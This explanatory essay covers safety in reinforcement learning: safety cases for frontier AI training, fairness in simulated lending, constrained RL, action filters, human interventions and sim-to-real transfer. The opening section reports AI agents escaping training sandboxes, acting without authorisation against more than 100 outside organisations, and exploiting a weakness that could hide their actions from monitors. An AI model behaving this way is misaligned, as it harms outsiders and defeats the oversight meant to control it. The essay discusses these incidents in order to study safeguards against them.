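The airline and nuclear power industries use safety cases because having had no accident yet doesn't prove that an airline or power station is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation.

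The proposal applies the requirement to training, even if no one ever uses the model. The idea predates the incidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covered decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also required safeguards during development, but only for models that reached its highest capability level, "Critical". On 7 August, after the intrusion, the company concluded that Astra might have reached that level.

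A safety case for a sandbox has to combine several protections. Suppose isolation fails in one run in 100,000 and monitors miss one escape in 20. If these failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens once in two million runs. But they may well be correlated, because an agent skilled enough to get out may also be skilled at hiding. In October, METR and Redwood reported a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

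In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's proposal would be a great improvement if fully carried out, though he wasn't sure it would be enough. OpenAI has since put part of it into practice. In a statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said that its safety cases now include large-scale tests in which its best models try to break out of their sandboxes. So far, the agents have found no easy route to the internet that would also hide them from the monitors. But the sandboxes still had connections for jobs such as logging and authentication, and Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services.

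OpenAI now trains its frontier models on a saved copy of the web. This protects real websites, but it makes the sandbox more like an ordinary simulator and probably brings back some of the reality gap. For example, an agent can learn to find a train time from a saved page, but not how a live booking system responds to an unusual request. Complete physical separation from the internet would be more secure, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, points out that research teams would then have to work at data centres around the world, and he doubts the extra security would be worth it.

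In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the July incident showed why developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

### When to apply the standards of direct use

Isolation depends on the agent's abilities as well as on the sandbox. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, and a model can get better at escaping during a single training run. Evidence of isolation is therefore out of date once the agent improves, just as test results for a policy are out of date once someone changes it.

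| Training setting | What keeps a mistake harmless | Standard to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | No connection between the program and a real machine | Indirect use |
| Sandbox with no outside connections, for an agent with little skill at breaking into computers | Isolation that engineers have tested against more skilled agents | Indirect use, until the agent catches up |
| Sandbox with filtered connections, for an agent skilled at breaking into computers | Filters and monitors that the agent may get around | Direct use |
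| Sandbox with open internet access | Only the way the agent has learned to behave | Direct use |

Composer 2's sandboxes have filtered connections, so the right standard for them depends on how good the model is at breaking into computers. In doubtful cases, the developer should have to show that isolation holds, because the people at risk are outsiders who can't inspect the sandbox and never agreed to take part. The Straits Times reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

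Under the standards of direct use, a developer must monitor an agent in training as closely as a released one and be able to stop it before it does serious harm. OpenAI met neither requirement in July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company had left these guardrails out of an evaluation designed to bring out the models' most dangerous abilities because it relied on the sandbox to contain the models.

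## Fairness when the people are simulated

A fully isolated simulator harms nobody during training, but the policy it produces may serve some people much worse than others after release. Fairness here means a comparison of outcomes between groups over time. If ȳ<sub>A,t</sub> is the average outcome in group A at step t, such as a credit score, and ȳ<sub>B,t</sub> is the average in group B, the quantity to watch is

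$$\text{gap}_t = \bar y_{B,t} - \bar y_{A,t}$$

One policy is fairer than another by this measure if it leads to a smaller gap, though a gap can also shrink because the better-off group becomes worse off.

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes at least eight other definitions of fairness that researchers use. One forbids an agent from favouring one action over another unless the favoured action has a higher Q-value. A policy could obey that rule and still increase a group's disadvantage, because Q-values reflect only what the reward measures.

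### Equal lending with unequal results

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, used bank loans to study how a fair decision can have unfair effects. In their model, an applicant's credit score determines the chance of repayment, and the bank chooses the lowest score at which it lends to each group. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. After one round of loans, the average score in a group has changed by

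$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

Here p(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the fraction of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in score for a borrower who starts at x.

Suppose the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. It then profits, on average, from applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Suppose also that repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 100. Borrowers' scores then rise, on average, if their chance of repaying is above 67%.

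| Chance of repaying | People in group A | People in group B | Bank's average profit per loan | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | +0.5 | +35 |
| 75% | 30 of 100 | None | −0.25 | +12.5 |
| 40% | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | −2 | −40 |

A bank that maximizes only profit applies the same cutoff to everyone and lends to 20% of group A and 80% of group B. The average score rises by 7 points in group A and 28 in group B, so using the same cutoff widens the gap by 21 points.

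A common remedy, demographic parity, requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. If group A makes up 40% of applicants, the most profitable common share is 50%, and group A's average rises by 10.75 points. But if group A makes up only 10%, the bank loses less profit by lending to 80% of both groups. Thirty of every 100 people in group A then get loans they will probably fail to repay, and the group's average falls by 1.25 points.

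Equal opportunity, another common criterion, requires the bank to lend to the same share of would-be repayers in each group. When group A makes up 10% of applicants, that share would be 90%. To reach it in group A, the bank must lend to about 85% of the group's members, and the average score falls by 3.2 points.

Liu and colleagues prove that both criteria can raise, lower or preserve the disadvantaged group's average score. A bank that only seeks profit never lowers it, provided that the bank refuses every loan that would hurt the borrower on average, as it does here. Neither criterion is always better. If the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that one is shifted downwards, and repayment rises linearly with the score, equal opportunity can avoid harm that equal lending rates cause. In other cases, a bank that follows equal opportunity lends to fewer people in the disadvantaged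 group than a profit-seeking bank would.

They suggest instead raising the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the example, the bank would lend to half of group A, at a cost of 7.5 units of profit per 100 people. This approach requires a good estimate of how loans change scores, which is what a lending simulator has to supply.

### Many rounds of loans

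D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model to many rounds in a 2020 study at Google. Srinivasan (2020) describes their simulation in *ML-fairness-gym*. The bank is the agent, and at each step it sees an applicant's score and group, then lends or refuses. If it lends, the simulator randomly determines whether the borrower repays and adjusts the score. The researchers compared a bank that maximised profit with one that also had to satisfy equal opportunity.

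Under equal opportunity, the disadvantaged group received significantly more loans, but the gap in credit scores grew wider than under profit-seeking. Whether the group was better off depends on which outcome is measured. A loan can pay for a car or a training course even if the borrower later defaults, but a credit score records only the default.

The simulation also showed that equal opportunity at every step does not guarantee equal opportunity overall. Suppose that in a strict year a bank lends to 50% of the applicants in each group who would repay, and in a generous year to 90%. An auditor who checked each year separately would find no difference between the groups. But if group B has 100 such applicants in each year, 140 of its 200 get loans, or 70%. If group A has 150 in the strict year and 50 in the generous one, 120 of its 200 get loans, or 60%.

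### How a simulator adds unfairness of its own

In these models the simulator describes both groups correctly, and the unfairness comes from the policy. A real simulator can add to the unfairness, because a group may be missing from it or poorly measured. Lending records show repayment only for people who received loans, so a group that banks mostly refused leaves few repayment records. Researchers also drop groups to keep a model simple. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) follows Liu and colleagues in using only the white and Black people in the FICO data, a widely used set of American credit scores. Its simulation therefore can't show how a policy would affect Asian or Hispanic borrowers.

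Measuring a group poorly can do as much harm as leaving it out. If the data wrongly put half of group A's best applicants at a 75% chance of repaying, a profit-seeking bank lends to 10 people instead of 20, and the group's average score rises by 3.5 points instead of 7. Liu and colleagues show that when a group's scores are underestimated, it generally receives too few loans. Fairness criteria are then more likely to help, because they increase lending that was too low.

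A simulator may also include a group but model its responses less accurately. The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator includes virtual children, for example, but that does not make its equations as accurate for children as for adults. Suppose the reality gap costs 1 point for 90% of people and 20 points for the other 10%. The average loss is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 20 = 2.9$$

An engineer who sees only this average might accept the policy, although one person in ten loses almost seven times as much. The average loss can even fall while the minority's loss rises. If a revised simulator reduces the majority's loss to 0.5 points but raises the minority's to 22, the average falls to 2.65. The simulation lemma would still reflect the minority's problem, because it depends on the largest error. A simple remedy is to report each group's loss, if the team has enough real data on each group to measure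 it.

A reward can also cause unfairness by leaving out something that matters to a group. The AI Economist's planner was rewarded for production and equality of income, so it had no incentive to set taxes that protect, say, people who care for relatives without pay. An omission can even cause harm to be counted as success. Suppose a bank's reward counts only wrong decisions, and an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying. The bank will be wrong half the time whether it lends or refuses. Now suppose it lends, the applicant defaults, and the default lowers their chance of repaying next time to 10%. Refusing them will then be right 90% of the time. The bank's accuracy has improved because the applicant's finances have got worse. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that such gains are possible in their version of the lending model, and conclude that a gain for the decision-maker is no evidence that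 the people affected are better off.

### Language models as simulated people

Engineers can simulate people with a language model instead of equations for human behaviour, for example by asking it to answer as a 70-year-old patient who has just received a diagnosis. The answers may sound convincing for every group but be less accurate for some. If a model's choices match those of real people 90% of the time in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and 60% of the time in the remaining tenth, the overall match is 87%. As with the 2.9-point average, the difference is visible only if each group's figure is reported separately.

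A test of simulated people has to compare the spread of responses within each group, not just the average, using real responses that were not used to build the simulator. Suppose the longest that real patients in some group will wait for an appointment varies evenly from 5 to 55 minutes, while every simulated patient will wait up to 30. The average limit is 30 minutes in both cases, but a scheduling policy that makes everyone wait 25 minutes would lose 40% of the real patients and none of the simulated ones.

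### What has to be known about people's responses

Designing a policy that is fair in the long run takes far more knowledge than checking one decision. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, set out what a lender would need. The probability that a person in group s moves from score x to score k in one step is

$$P(k\,|\,x,s) = \sum_{d,\,y} g(k\,|\,x,d,y,s)\;\pi(d\,|\,x,s)\;\ell(y\,|\,x,s)$$

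The policy π gives the probability of each decision d (lend or refuse). The lender also needs ℓ, the probability that the person can repay (y), and g, the probability of each new score after that decision and outcome. With these, the lender can search for a policy under which the scores in each group settle into a stable, fair distribution. If people can eventually move from any score to any other, and scores do not move in fixed cycles, the population reaches that distribution from any starting point.

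The hard part is specifying g. Rateike and colleagues sorted the FICO scores into four bands, which gives 32 starting situations when combined with two groups, two decisions and two outcomes. For each situation, g must include a probability for every band the person might move to. The FICO data describe people at a single time, so they contain none of these probabilities, and Rateike and colleagues had to assume them. They tried three versions. In the first, refusals have no effect. In the second, refused applicants work to improve their scores, and in the third, they become discouraged and their scores fall.

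They then ran two policies for 200 steps. One maximised profit while keeping equal opportunity, and the other maximised people's ability to repay without letting the lender make a loss. In the version where refusals have no effect, the policy that maximised ability to repay was the fairer of the two for about 40 steps, then became highly unfair. If each step were a year, a real trial would take about 40 years to reveal the problem.

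A forecast over that period also assumes that g and ℓ stay the same. Rateike and colleagues defend this assumption for shorter periods and say the policy would need updating if people's responses changed. Liu and colleagues kept to a single step partly because, over a long period, changes in the wider economy may matter more than lending decisions.

Records that follow the same people over time could replace some of the assumptions, but Rateike and colleagues note that few such datasets exist for fairness research. Experts can supply the missing probabilities but may build in their existing beliefs. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead uses records that include an earlier model's prediction and a measure of how each person later fared, and it requires a new model to meet a fairness limit based on those later effects. This avoids guessing g, but it works only if someone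 recorded the later effects, and the records provide little evidence about decisions that the earlier model rarely made.

### Comparing policies before anyone is affected

The main advantage of simulated people is that researchers can measure disparities and compare policies before anyone real is refused a loan or given one they can't repay. This is especially useful when outcomes take years to appear. The peer-reviewed version of the long-term study, *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024), notes that university students take three to six years to graduate and that some loans run for 30 years. A policy that learned only from such results would change only every few years, and each version's mistakes would harm people, often unequally.

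Simulation can also count the later profit from a loan, which a comparison on a fixed set of records leaves out. Without that profit, fairness usually seems to cost the lender money. Suppose an applicant in the lending example has exactly an 80% chance of repaying, so that a loan earns the bank nothing on average, and that repaying would raise the chance to 90%. The next loan would then earn 0.5 units on average, so lending now is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 units later, even if the bank refuses further loans to anyone who defaults. Refusing the applicant earns nothing now or later if the chance stays at 80%.

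Valdrighi and colleagues generalise this argument. They prove that if lending to such borderline applicants in the disadvantaged group makes them better prospects for the lender, a policy that gives little or no weight to the worst-off group is never the best choice. Once the population has changed, some fairer policy will do at least as well on both profit and fairness, and better on one. The result needs further conditions if fairness means equal outcomes, because the bank might equalise outcomes by refusing good applicants in the advantaged group. The proof depends on the assumed effects of loans, which a lender should measure, and does not establish that fairness pays in any actual market.

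The serious objection to studying fairness in simulators is that their makers choose which groups and outcomes can be seen, and those choices can determine the answer in advance. In Liu and colleagues' model, a default lowers the borrower's score, so lending too freely can harm a group. When Rateike and colleagues assumed that refusals have no effect, they also assumed that a default leaves the score unchanged, so the harm that Liu and colleagues warned about can't occur in that simulation.

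Dankloff, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, observes that research on long-term fairness mainly models how decisions change applicants' qualifications. But a person with a good credit score may never apply if all their friends were refused, and a simulator with a fixed stream of applicants would miss this.

Defenders of simulation can reply that these assumptions are at least written down. Outsiders can dispute them, add a group, or run the same policy under different responses, as Rateike and colleagues did with refusals. Those researchers also recommend involving affected communities in choosing the long-term goals. That helps only if the developer publishes the simulator and the people affected have the means to examine it.

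Like a simulation, a real trial measures only the outcomes that someone chose to record, but only real people can complain about a harm that nobody thought to measure. A simulation is therefore better evidence that a policy could be unfair than that it will be fair. If a disparity appears under plausible assumptions, the developer has a reason to change the policy or investigate further, but even if none appears, the developer still has to check each group's outcomes after release.

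## The harm of trial and error in the real world, and ways to limit it

A developer who checks outcomes after release learns about a harm only after someone has suffered it. Likewise, when an agent learning in the real setting tries an unfamiliar action, it learns about any harm only after causing it. A short calculation shows how much harm can occur before the agent learns to avoid it.

### How many harms a comparison takes

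Suppose a hospital has two ways of dosing a drug. One harms 2% of patients and the other 1%, but nobody knows which is which. By the usual statistical standards, a trial should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of patients each option then needs is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.0196+0.0099}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

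The worse option harms about 46 of its 2,300 patients and the better one 23, so the comparison causes about 23 extra harms. If the rates were 0.2% and 0.1%, each option would need about 23,500 patients, but there would still be about 23 extra harms. Rarer harms make the trial longer without reducing the extra harms, because the trial compares the options by counting harms.

Adaptive methods reduce the harm by acting on results as they arrive. Thompson sampling, for example, picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Suppose each option has had 1,000 patients, with 20 harms under the first and 10 under the second. The probability that the second is safer is then about 96%, so only about 4% of the next patients get the first. That is roughly 100 of the remaining 2,600 patients, and about one extra harm. The total is about 11 extra harms instead of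 23, and would be lower still if the method adapted from the first patient. However, the hospital learns less about the worse option, and unlucky early results can make the method rarely choose the better one for a long time.

No method can reduce the number of harms from exploration to zero without prior knowledge. Suppose the current treatment harms 1% of patients, and a new one harms either 0.5% or 2%, with even odds. An agent that never tries the new treatment sees the same data in both cases, so it can't learn whether to adopt it. Each trial that harms a patient multiplies the odds in favor of the 2% figure by 4, and each harmless trial multiplies them by 0.985. If the new treatment does harm 2% of patients, these odds, at their average rate of growth, reach 19 to 1 after about 230 trials, which cause two or three more harms than the current treatment would have.

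Prior knowledge reduces the number of trials needed. If animal tests or a simulator had already put the odds of the bad case at 9 to 1, about 58 trials would be enough. But if the treatment was really the good one, which halves the harm, an agent that gave up when the odds of the bad case reached 19 to 1 could have up to a 47% chance of abandoning it.

### A limit on expected harm

Engineers can give the agent a separate cost signal, such as 1 for every injury, and set a limit d on its expected total. This is called constrained reinforcement learning:

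$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

Here C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs under the policy π. A common method turns the limit into a price, λ. The agent maximises J − λC, the engineers measure the cost of the resulting policy, and the price changes in proportion to the excess:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C-d)\right)$$

With the limit d at 0.05 and the step size η at 10, a measured cost of 0.25 raises the penalty weight by 2, and a cost of 0.03 lowers it by 0.2. If training goes well, the weight settles where the policy just meets the limit. Until then the policy may exceed the limit, which is harmless in a simulator but not in deployment. Starting with a high weight helps, but it makes the agent too cautious early in training.

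Using this limit assumes that average damage is the right quantity to restrict. Suppose one delivery robot scrapes a wall every day, causing damage of 0.05. Another causes no damage on 999 days out of 1,000 and damage of 50 on the other day. Both have an expected daily damage of 0.05, so both satisfy the limit, although the second robot will eventually cause a disaster.

The best policy under a limit on average harm may include deliberate risks. Suppose a cautious policy earns a reward of 60 a day and causes no harm, while a bold one earns 100 and causes 1 unit of harm. If the limit d on average daily harm is 0.05, the best mixture runs the bold policy on 5% of days and earns an average of 62 a day. This mixture meets the limit, but the limit doesn't protect the people exposed to the bold policy on the days it runs.

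Engineers can instead limit the average cost of the worst 1% of days. That average is 0.05 for the robot that scrapes walls and 5 for the other robot, so a limit of 1 would exclude the dangerous robot. However, they can only calculate it if they know about the rare day, and a learner that has run for 100 days has probably not encountered it.

### A filter on actions

A filter checks each action before it happens. The policy proposes an action a in state s, a model f̂ predicts what the action would lead to, and the filter lets it through only if the predicted state is in a set that engineers consider safe. Otherwise a backup action runs instead:

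$$a_{\text{run}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \hat f(s,a) \in S_{\text{safe}} \\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unlike a limit on the average, this can prevent individual accidents, including during training. But it has to check more than one step ahead. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop. If it is 50 metres from a wall, it will be safe for the next tenth of a second but can no longer avoid a crash. The safe set should therefore contain only states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely.

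The filter also needs a model, and that model can be wrong just as a simulator can. Suppose a server room must stay below 27°C and is now at 26°C. The model predicts that a setting will warm the room by 0.6 degrees, so the filter allows it. If the true effect is twice as large, the room reaches 27.2°C, which is above the limit. A safety margin of half a degree would have blocked the setting, but it would also block many harmless ones.

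As in a simulator, optimisation makes errors matter more, so a filter that judges nearly all actions correctly can still pass a bad one that the agent then picks. The cooling agent of Luo and colleagues filtered 100,000 candidate settings for each decision. If such a filter wrongly passed only 1 candidate in 10,000, ten bad ones would remain. The agent could well choose one of them, because it looks for the lowest predicted energy use and settings that cool too little tend to use little energy.

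### A person who can block actions

A person watching the agent can recognise dangers that nobody wrote down, as the cooling plant's facility managers could, and stop an action or take over the controls before harm occurs. This assumes that the danger is visible in time, that the person judges it correctly and that their attention lasts. Someone has time to check a cooling plant's decisions, which come every five minutes, but not those of a tokamak controller that acts 10,000 times a second. Even a person who catches 95% of dangerous actions misses 50 in every 1,000.

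Blocking therefore has to affect the agent's training, so that it learns to propose fewer actions that need blocking. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of each intervention as a negative reward. This method assumes only that the person had a reason to step in, not that what they did next was good.

That modest assumption seems wise. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people with experience of operating robots remotely supervise a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by reference estimates of each action's long-term value. However, these figures measure progress on a task, and someone may be good at preventing collisions without being good at threading a part into a hole.

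Intervening more often may also slow learning. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that operators complete the task for the robot in the first three to five attempts, then often hold back. If the robot later wanders off in an unrelated direction, the operator should let it explore until time runs out, and give another full demonstration only after five failures in a row. Safety boundaries stay in place throughout. Without them, an operator who is there to protect people couldn't follow this advice, because a wandering robot might hit someone.

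Software can take over some of the human supervision. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues had a person oversee agents playing Atari games for about four hours, then trained a program to imitate the person's decisions to block actions. The program prevented every catastrophe when catastrophes were simple to recognise, but only reduced the number of more complex ones. Like other learned filters, it misjudged some of the situations the agents found.

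### Updates accepted only with high confidence

The remaining protection applies to the policy as a whole. The current policy stays in charge while the learning algorithm prepares a candidate, and the candidate replaces it only if data show with high confidence that it is better. Thomas and colleagues developed methods of this kind in 2015. In outline, engineers

1. split the data from the current policy into two parts;
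2. use one part to train the candidate;
3. use the other to estimate the candidate's value and subtract a margin for chance;
4. accept the candidate only if the result is still higher than the current policy's value.

If single estimates lie in a range of width b, and x̄ is the average of n of them, a simple lower limit that holds with probability 1 − δ is

$$\bar x - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

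Suppose the current policy succeeds in 80% of cases and the candidate appears to succeed in 84%. With b at 1 and δ at 5%, the margin falls below 4 percentage points after about 940 cases. This assumes someone has run the candidate. Engineers can avoid the possible harm of running it by reweighting old records through off-policy evaluation, but this can require much more data. If some records count ten times, b rises to 10 and the test needs about 94,000 cases.

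With a 5% error rate per test, the risk of accepting a worse policy also grows with repeated tests. If an algorithm proposed 20 candidates that were all worse than the current policy, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 64%. Dividing the error rate δ by 20 keeps the overall risk at 5% but doubles the number of cases each test needs.

The guarantee holds only if the setting stays the same between the test and the release, and only for the outcome engineers measured. It also doesn't remove the need to explore, because the current policy has to vary its actions a little to produce useful records, and people are exposed to those variations.

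### How a simulator can make real trials cheaper

A simulator can supply prior knowledge that reduces the number of trials needed on the real system. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, show that the obvious approach of training a policy in simulation and tuning it on the real system can leave most of the simulator's information unused. They propose transferring ways of exploring instead of a finished policy, because finding out how an object behaves may only require touching it, while solving a task may require very precise movements.

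They assume that the simulator and the real system differ only in the probabilities of what follows each action, and by at most ε<sub>sim</sub>, which is half the sum e used in the simulation lemma. By a version of that lemma, if an attempt lasts H steps and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the simulator's best policy loses at most 2H²ε<sub>sim</sub> in the real system. Closing this gap takes real trials.

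A combination lock shows why the number can be enormous. The agent presses one of two buttons at each step, and it must press button 1 every time to reach the state where it can find the best reward. The simulator models every step correctly except the last, so the best policy in the simulator presses button 2 at every step. An agent that presses at random reaches the state it needs about once in 2<sup>H−1</sup> attempts, or once in 524,000 when H is 20. Starting from the simulator's policy and adding occasional random presses is even slower, because that policy keeps pressing the wrong button. But if engineers use the simulator to train a set of policies that together reach every state, one of them will press button 1 every time. That policy reaches the same state on the real lock, where the agent soon discovers the simulator's mistake.

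Their algorithm therefore trains such a set of exploration policies in the simulator. In the real system it follows one of them up to a randomly chosen step, acts at random for the rest of the attempt and fits Q-values to the data. It then runs both the learned policy and the simulator's best policy in the real system and keeps the better one. The theorem states that with T real attempts this finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best, provided that

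$$\epsilon_{\text{sim}} \le \frac{\lambda^{\star}_{\min}}{64\,k\,H A^3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad T \ge c\,\frac{k^2H^{16}}{\epsilon^8}\,\log\frac{H|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

Here A is the number of actions, and k is the number of features that describe how the system moves from state to state. λ*<sub>min</sub> measures how easily policies can reach the least accessible of these features in the simulator, c is a constant, and |𝓕| is the number of value functions the algorithm chooses from. The proof also requires that these functions can represent the values that arise during learning.

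The random actions at the end of each attempt are essential because a policy that covers everything in the simulator may miss parts of the real system. Under the theorem's conditions, the policy still gets close to those parts, and the number of remaining steps grows only with the logarithm of the quantities involved. A random search over so few steps is feasible. The condition on the simulator doesn't depend on the required accuracy ε, so a sufficiently good simulator helps the agent get arbitrarily close to the best policy, given enough real attempts.

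The theorem describes how the number of attempts grows with the number of steps, H, but its figures are useless as a practical estimate. With direct transfer and random exploration, the worst case grows like 2<sup>H</sup>, while the new guarantee grows like H<sup>16</sup>. At 20 steps, 2<sup>H</sup> is about a million and H<sup>16</sup> is about 650 billion billion. Even ignoring the guarantee's other factors, H<sup>16</sup> becomes smaller only beyond about 100 steps. The guarantee also requires a very accurate simulator. For a 20-step lock, the version of the result for that example allows errors of at most about 0.0006% in the simulator's probabilities.

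The robot experiment is better evidence that the idea is practical. Wagenmaker and colleagues had a Franka robot arm push a puck from the middle of a table to its edge. They trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million simulated steps, rewarding each for making progress on the task and for behaving differently from the others. No policy from the simulator could do the task on the real arm straight away, even though training had varied the table's friction. The team then tuned the simulator's best policy on the arm, which failed in all six runs using only that policy's own attempts but succeeded in all six when the exploration policies also supplied data. If the methods were equally good, a split that extreme would occur about once in 460 experiments.

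The experiment covered one task on one robot arm, where a misdirected puck would hurt nobody. Policies that seek variety may need fewer trials but take more risks in each. Near people or fragile equipment, the method would still need a safety filter or a limit on harm, because the theorem covers only the number of attempts.

### Oralytics

In Oralytics, a dental-health programme, researchers used a simulator to choose the learning algorithm, then let it learn from its use with people. Participants get a phone app and an electric toothbrush with sensors, and twice a day the algorithm decides whether to send a message encouraging brushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles.

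The early simulators lacked data on how people respond to prompts, a serious gap because this was the effect the algorithm was meant to learn. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the designers had records of 32 people who brushed for 28 days with an earlier version of the toothbrush, but nobody had sent those people any messages. The designers therefore had to rely on assumptions and expert advice to simulate the responses. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that a pilot with 10 participants followed in spring 2023.

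The simulators could still help with design choices. Each person would provide only 140 decisions in 70 days, too few to learn much about that person from such noisy data. In every version of the simulator, an algorithm that learned one policy from everyone's pooled data did better than one that learned a separate policy for each person, so the team chose pooling.

The main trial enrolled 79 people, about five every two weeks. The algorithm, a form of Thompson sampling, updated its policy every Sunday using all the data so far. Clinical trial rules required the team to register the algorithm in advance and discouraged them from changing it during the trial. Although the policy kept changing, the procedure for updating it was fixed, so people could examine that procedure beforehand.

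The team also planned for failures. Every morning the system sent each phone a schedule for the full 70 days, so a phone that lost contact could follow the last schedule it had received. This mattered in November and January, when two-day outages each affected 23 or 24 people. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it chose messages at random, and it left faulty data out of the updates. Despite these safeguards, an error in saving seven participants' data left only 72 participants for analysis.

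Trella and colleagues then built a new simulator from the trial's data and simulated the trial 500 times with each design. Pooling gave an average of 69.7 seconds of good brushing, compared with 69.4 for separate policies. The team concluded that pooling had been worthwhile, but the gain was only 0.3 seconds, and there was practically no difference at the 25th percentile of brushers.

The team used the same simulator to check whether the algorithm had learned anything. During the trial, the algorithm appeared to learn that prompts worked in certain situations, but random variation can produce such a trend. The team therefore simulated trials in which prompts had no effect in a given situation and measured how often a similar trend appeared. The simulations supported the finding that an evening prompt helped people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day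 before. They also supported the finding that a morning prompt did not help people who already brushed well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. A third apparent finding, that morning prompts helped poor brushers who had received more prompts and not opened the app, was probably due to chance.

The algorithm therefore learned something real from a small group of people. Judging whether their teeth benefited requires the trial's main health analysis. The learning was also acceptable because a mistaken action usually led to nothing worse than an unwanted notification. The same algorithm would need much stronger safeguards if it were choosing drug doses.

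The HeartSteps team has since avoided the gap in the early Oralytics data. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) uses data from an earlier trial with heart patients, in which the system had a 50% chance of sending each activity suggestion. This randomization lets the researchers estimate the suggestions' effects. They use the data to build a simulator for a forthcoming trial and to set the new algorithm's starting assumptions.

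### From data-centre cooling to robots

In 2018, Lazic and colleagues at Google reported an early industrial case in which an agent started without a simulator and learned to control the fans and water valves cooling a server floor. It first changed the controls in small random steps within a range that engineers considered safe. From a few hours of these trials, it learned a simple linear model of how the controls affected temperature and airflow, which it used as a simulator for planning. It then kept conditions within their limits and cooled more efficiently than the existing controllers. The random steps provided deliberate variation, which Luo and colleagues' old records lacked. Engineers' prior knowledge of a conservative range made the exploration safe, and a server floor warms slowly, which leaves time to correct a mistake.

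Robots have less room for error, and each attempt takes time even if nothing breaks. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) measured the time, joint movement and human help that each attempt used. In the experiment, a home-built arm puts a cube in a tray and then takes it out, so that each task sets up the other. The policies were frozen, so the experiment did not measure how much practice would improve them.

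In 51 minutes of robot time, failures took up 27% of the running time when the robot simply kept trying, and 36% when it called for help after two failures in a row. With only five sessions, that difference could be due to chance. Calling for help had little benefit, though, because failures didn't come in runs. After a failed attempt to place the cube, the next one succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same as the overall rate of 28 out of 47. The researchers propose that a robot should choose what to practise by the expected gain in skill minus a penalty for time, wear and human attention.

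The main burden has been human attention. In HIL-SERL, an operator watches the robot learn and takes over with a hand controller whenever it goes wrong. Several teams have tried to automate this work. Lin and colleagues compared four methods on one robot arm, using five tasks that included plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. At each stage, their own method chooses among the learning policy, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, and a hand-structured program for the task.

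| Who or what helps the robot during training | Average success afterwards | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| An operator (HIL-SERL) | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| Automatic recovery based on one demonstration (AutoSERL) | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| A recovery policy learned beforehand (UniIntervene) | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| A helper that learns along with the policy (UniIntervene++) | 89.67% | 0.77% |

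Training the new method took between 29 minutes, for the USB connector, and 131 minutes, for moving a ring. The success rates come from 60 test attempts per task, so the new method's lead of 6 percentage points over the operator's method amounts to 18 more successes in 300 attempts.

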